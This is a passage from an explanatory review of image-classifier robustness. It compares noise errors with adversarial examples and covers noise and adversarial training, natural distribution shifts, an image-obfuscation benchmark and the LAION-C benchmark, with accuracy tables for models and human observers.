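where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1% this point is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is much further from the clean image, at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt n$ for an image of $n$ numbers. That is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The nearest error is therefore over 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy in the first case, and over 160 times closer in the second.

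The difference arises because random noise spreads its change over thousands of directions, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one that leads straight to the decision boundary. So if a network makes even a few errors on noisy images, an attacker should be able to find an error very close to the clean image.

The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network mislabels 1% of noisy copies, then used a PGD attack to search for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the predicted line. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away from the original photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189.

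Noise training and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise that networks could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased noise tolerance more than adversarial training did but increased the distance less, which is consistent with the results of Rusak and colleagues.

For attacks that start from a noisy image, part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all error regions that contain the same share μ of the noisy copies, a region behind a flat boundary is furthest from a typical copy. So for any network with an error rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$.

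Making noisy images hard to attack would thus require almost perfect accuracy in noise. At σ = 0.6, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error can reach 5 only if the error rate is below $10^{-15}$. Training on the test noise falls far short of this accuracy. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15, it correctly labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

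The flat-boundary formula describes rare errors in mild noise better than the frequent errors on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of clean photographs. If the boundary were flat, at most half the noisy copies of each correctly labeled photograph would cross it, so the total error could not exceed 62%. The measured error on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is about 71%.

A network can also resist attacks without handling noise better. Ford and colleagues examined a network adversarially trained on handwritten digits. It appears to have learned to compare each pixel with a threshold, which removes small changes. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it scored 78.2%, while an ordinary network scored 96.9%.

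Even so, the link is a useful check on claims about robustness to attacks. Several published defences only hid the gradient that attackers follow, and none of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. VOneNet passes this check, since it gained six points on ImageNet-C's noise corruptions.

### Training on attacks and testing on corruptions

If errors on noisy images and errors under attack are closely related, adversarial training should help with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it helped on CIFAR-10, but Rusak and colleagues found that it did not help on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10 average covers a slightly different set of corruptions and leaves out Gaussian noise.

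| Network | Average | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 76.3 | 59.3 | 74.0 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 80.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 39.2 | 27.0 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 29.1 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
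| ImageNet, ResNet-152, ordinary training | 45.0 | 34.3 | 50.5 | 49.1 | 42.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, adversarial training | 35.0 | 34.4 | 54.1 | 4.6 | 9.3 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast in every case. Noise training has the same weakness, but on ImageNet the losses from adversarial training were far larger. Fog and contrast account for nearly half of ResNet-50's fall from 39.2% to 29.1%. Much of the rest probably reflects its lower accuracy on all images, including clean ones. (The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also had extra denoising layers, so training may not be the only cause of its losses.)

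On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did about as well on average as training with Gaussian noise with σ of up to 0.1, which reached 81.2%. Noise training did better on noise but worse on blur. Raising the limit on σ to 0.4 lowered the average to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's, so noise training can do harm when the noise is too strong for small images.

Kireev and colleagues, who had described σ-overfitting, also found that adversarial training can improve accuracy on common corruptions if the attacks used in training are weak enough. The ImageNet results above show that a network built to withstand attacks can be a poor choice for a camera that has to work in fog, but they don't show that every form of adversarial training harms corruption robustness.

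### Natural changes in photographs

Some test sets differ from ImageNet's photographs without any deliberate corruption, which researchers call a natural distribution shift. ImageNetV2 is a second set of test photographs, collected in nearly the same way as the original test set. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.

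*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness to synthetic corruptions transferred little to natural shifts. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, who introduced DeepAugment, found some transfer. Both results can be right if transfer depends on how the new images differ from the training images.

Training on altered images can help with renditions, such as paintings and drawings. In experiments by Piper and colleagues, PRIME's gain on renditions was about two-thirds of its gain on ImageNet-C. Renditions have unusual colours and textures, and PRIME changes both in its training images. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of ordinary quality, without the grain or blur that noise training prepares a network for, so there is little reason to expect a gain on it.

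These results don't directly answer the night-camera developer's question, because paintings and new daylight photographs don't contain sensor grain. Real grain may also differ from the Gaussian noise in her training images once the camera's software has smoothed and compressed the picture. Ford and colleagues found with light compression that such a difference can matter a great deal. So she should collect and label a set of real night photographs for the final test, even if all her training noise is artificial.

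### Pictures disguised to avoid a filter

People who post banned pictures online sometimes alter them to get past automatic filters. The changes can be visible, as long as viewers can still recognise the content. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) imitates these alterations with 22 obfuscations of ImageNet photographs, including covering them with text or icons, interleaving them with strips of another picture, twisting them into swirls, and redoing them in the style of a painting.

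The researchers tuned each obfuscation to fool a large network while leaving at least 48 of 50 sample pictures recognisable to people. Networks could train on 19 of the obfuscations and were tested on the other three. A network got credit for a picture only if it chose the right category out of 16 under all three test obfuscations.

Residual networks of all sizes reached high accuracy on the 19 obfuscations they were trained on, but improved much less on the three left out of training. A ResNet-200 trained on all 19 did clearly worse on the test than large vision transformers and modern convolutional networks that were not trained on any of them. The best model, a transformer, reached about 62%. The large models had also trained on more images, so the comparison doesn't show that their architecture caused the difference.

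The limited transfer followed the similarity rule of Mintun and colleagues. For example, training on pictures with a changed perspective helped slightly with a test obfuscation that placed the picture at an angle on a phone screen or in a window. When Stimberg and colleagues added more obfuscations to the training set, certain ones raised test accuracy sharply and the rest barely changed it. AugMix, which does well on ImageNet-C, greatly improved accuracy on one test obfuscation but brought no gain on the phone-screen pictures.

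Stimberg and colleagues also took a ResNet-50 trained on the obfuscations and tested it on eight other versions of ImageNet, including new photographs, renditions and sketches. Accuracy rose on all eight, but only slightly on most. The largest gain was on ImageNet-C, mainly on noise corruptions and at higher severities. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that the obfuscations, like noise, force a network to work with less information. A simpler explanation is that some training images contained a kind of noise, since one obfuscation adds random colour shifts to small blocks and another sometimes rebuilds the picture from random dots.

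The researchers doubt that training on noise would help with their obfuscations, though they did not test it. Adversarial training, with attacks of up to 4/255 per pixel, lowered accuracy on the three test obfuscations. It improved accuracy on seven of the 19 training obfuscations when the network had trained only on clean pictures and attacks.

### Web images and ImageNet-C scores

ImageNet-C is no longer very difficult for large models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 40 models had scored 60% or more by mid-2025. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 39%, and Rusak and colleagues' best noise-trained version scores 53%.

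Li and colleagues point out that the corruptions in ImageNet-C may no longer be new to the networks tested on it. Many large models have trained on huge collections of web images such as LAION, and the web is full of grainy, blurred and compressed pictures. When they searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, they easily found similar images. A large model could therefore score well because its training data happened to include similar corruptions.

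Such images don't need to be common, since a very small share was enough in Mintun and colleagues' experiments. On the obfuscation benchmark, CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions, did better on the phone-screen pictures than a comparable model trained with ordinary labels, but slightly worse on the two less natural test obfuscations. Stimberg and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contained pictures like the phone-screen ones.

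This evidence is indirect. A direct test would remove the corrupted pictures from a web collection, train the same model again and measure how much its ImageNet-C score falls. Li and colleagues instead built a new benchmark, LAION-C, with distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- mosaic, which replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of a similar colour
- glitches, which shift parts of the picture sideways and separate its colour channels
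- vertical lines, which redraw the picture in short, bent strokes
- geometric shapes, up to 1,000 of them, laid over the picture
- stickers, which are up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs
- a luminance checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares

Each distortion has five strengths. At the strongest, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer does no better than chance. The pictures fall into 16 categories of 273 each.

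To check that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, the researchers compared both with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures differences in the average and spread of network features between two image collections. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C's images are less like typical web images. But a distance between whole collections can miss a few similar images, as Mintun and colleagues showed for the distance between averages, so LAION may still contain some mosaics or glitched pictures.

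### Models and people on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two vision-language models that answer questions about images (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Model or observer | All six distortions | Mosaic | Glitches | Checkerboard | Stickers |
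|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a very large vision transformer | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H, pre-trained on LAION | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| Best human observer | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
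| Average human observer | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

EVA-G was less than nine points more accurate than this ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs, but nearly 48 points more accurate on LAION-C. If LAION-C's distortions really are rare on the web, training on similar distortions can't explain all of the large models' lead. They must also be generally better at recognising objects in unfamiliar conditions.

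The table doesn't show whether size, data, training or structure produced the improvement, but web images alone are not enough to produce it. Of two mid-sized transformers with almost the same clean accuracy, the one pre-trained on LAION's web images scored 36.4% on LAION-C, and the one pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%. The ImageNet-21K model also used smaller image patches and heavier augmentation, either of which could explain its higher score.

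In 2018, people were far more robust than networks that had not trained on the test distortion. On LAION-C, the best models equal or exceed people overall, though people remain slightly ahead on mosaics and glitches. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the row for the best human observer appears to combine several people, which makes it a demanding standard for the models.

Some of the models' lead over people may come from clues that people don't use. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on what remains of the background. Greater robustness has also not made large models see as people do, since the models and the people tended to fail on different pictures. Their agreement stayed below about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

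GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored above the average person and below the best person. Both date from 2024 and newer models have replaced them, so their scores may understate what current systems can do. None of the six distortions is random pixel noise, so the test does not directly measure how well such models handle it.

ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models similarly but not identically. Among the 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks ordered about 83% of pairs the same way (Kendall's τ = 0.66). ImageNet-C remains a reasonable test for networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clear photographs, including all the networks with V1 front-ends tested on it. But a high ImageNet-C score no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar corruptions.

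### Matched training on a large model

Large models still gain from training on the exact test distortions. To check that the LAION-C pictures contained enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-trained ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
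|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Clean, 16 categories | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Average accuracy over the six distortions rose by about 30 points, to 88%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Li and colleagues don't recommend this as a way to make models robust in general, because the fine-tuned model probably relies on features specific to these distortions. They did not report how it performed on other corruptions.

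A developer who knows her test conditions could fine-tune a large pre-trained model on her camera's grain, if the camera has enough computing power to run the model. She should first measure the model's accuracy on real night photographs, because the pre-training may already have included grainy pictures. If accuracy is already high, fine-tuning on noise may add little.
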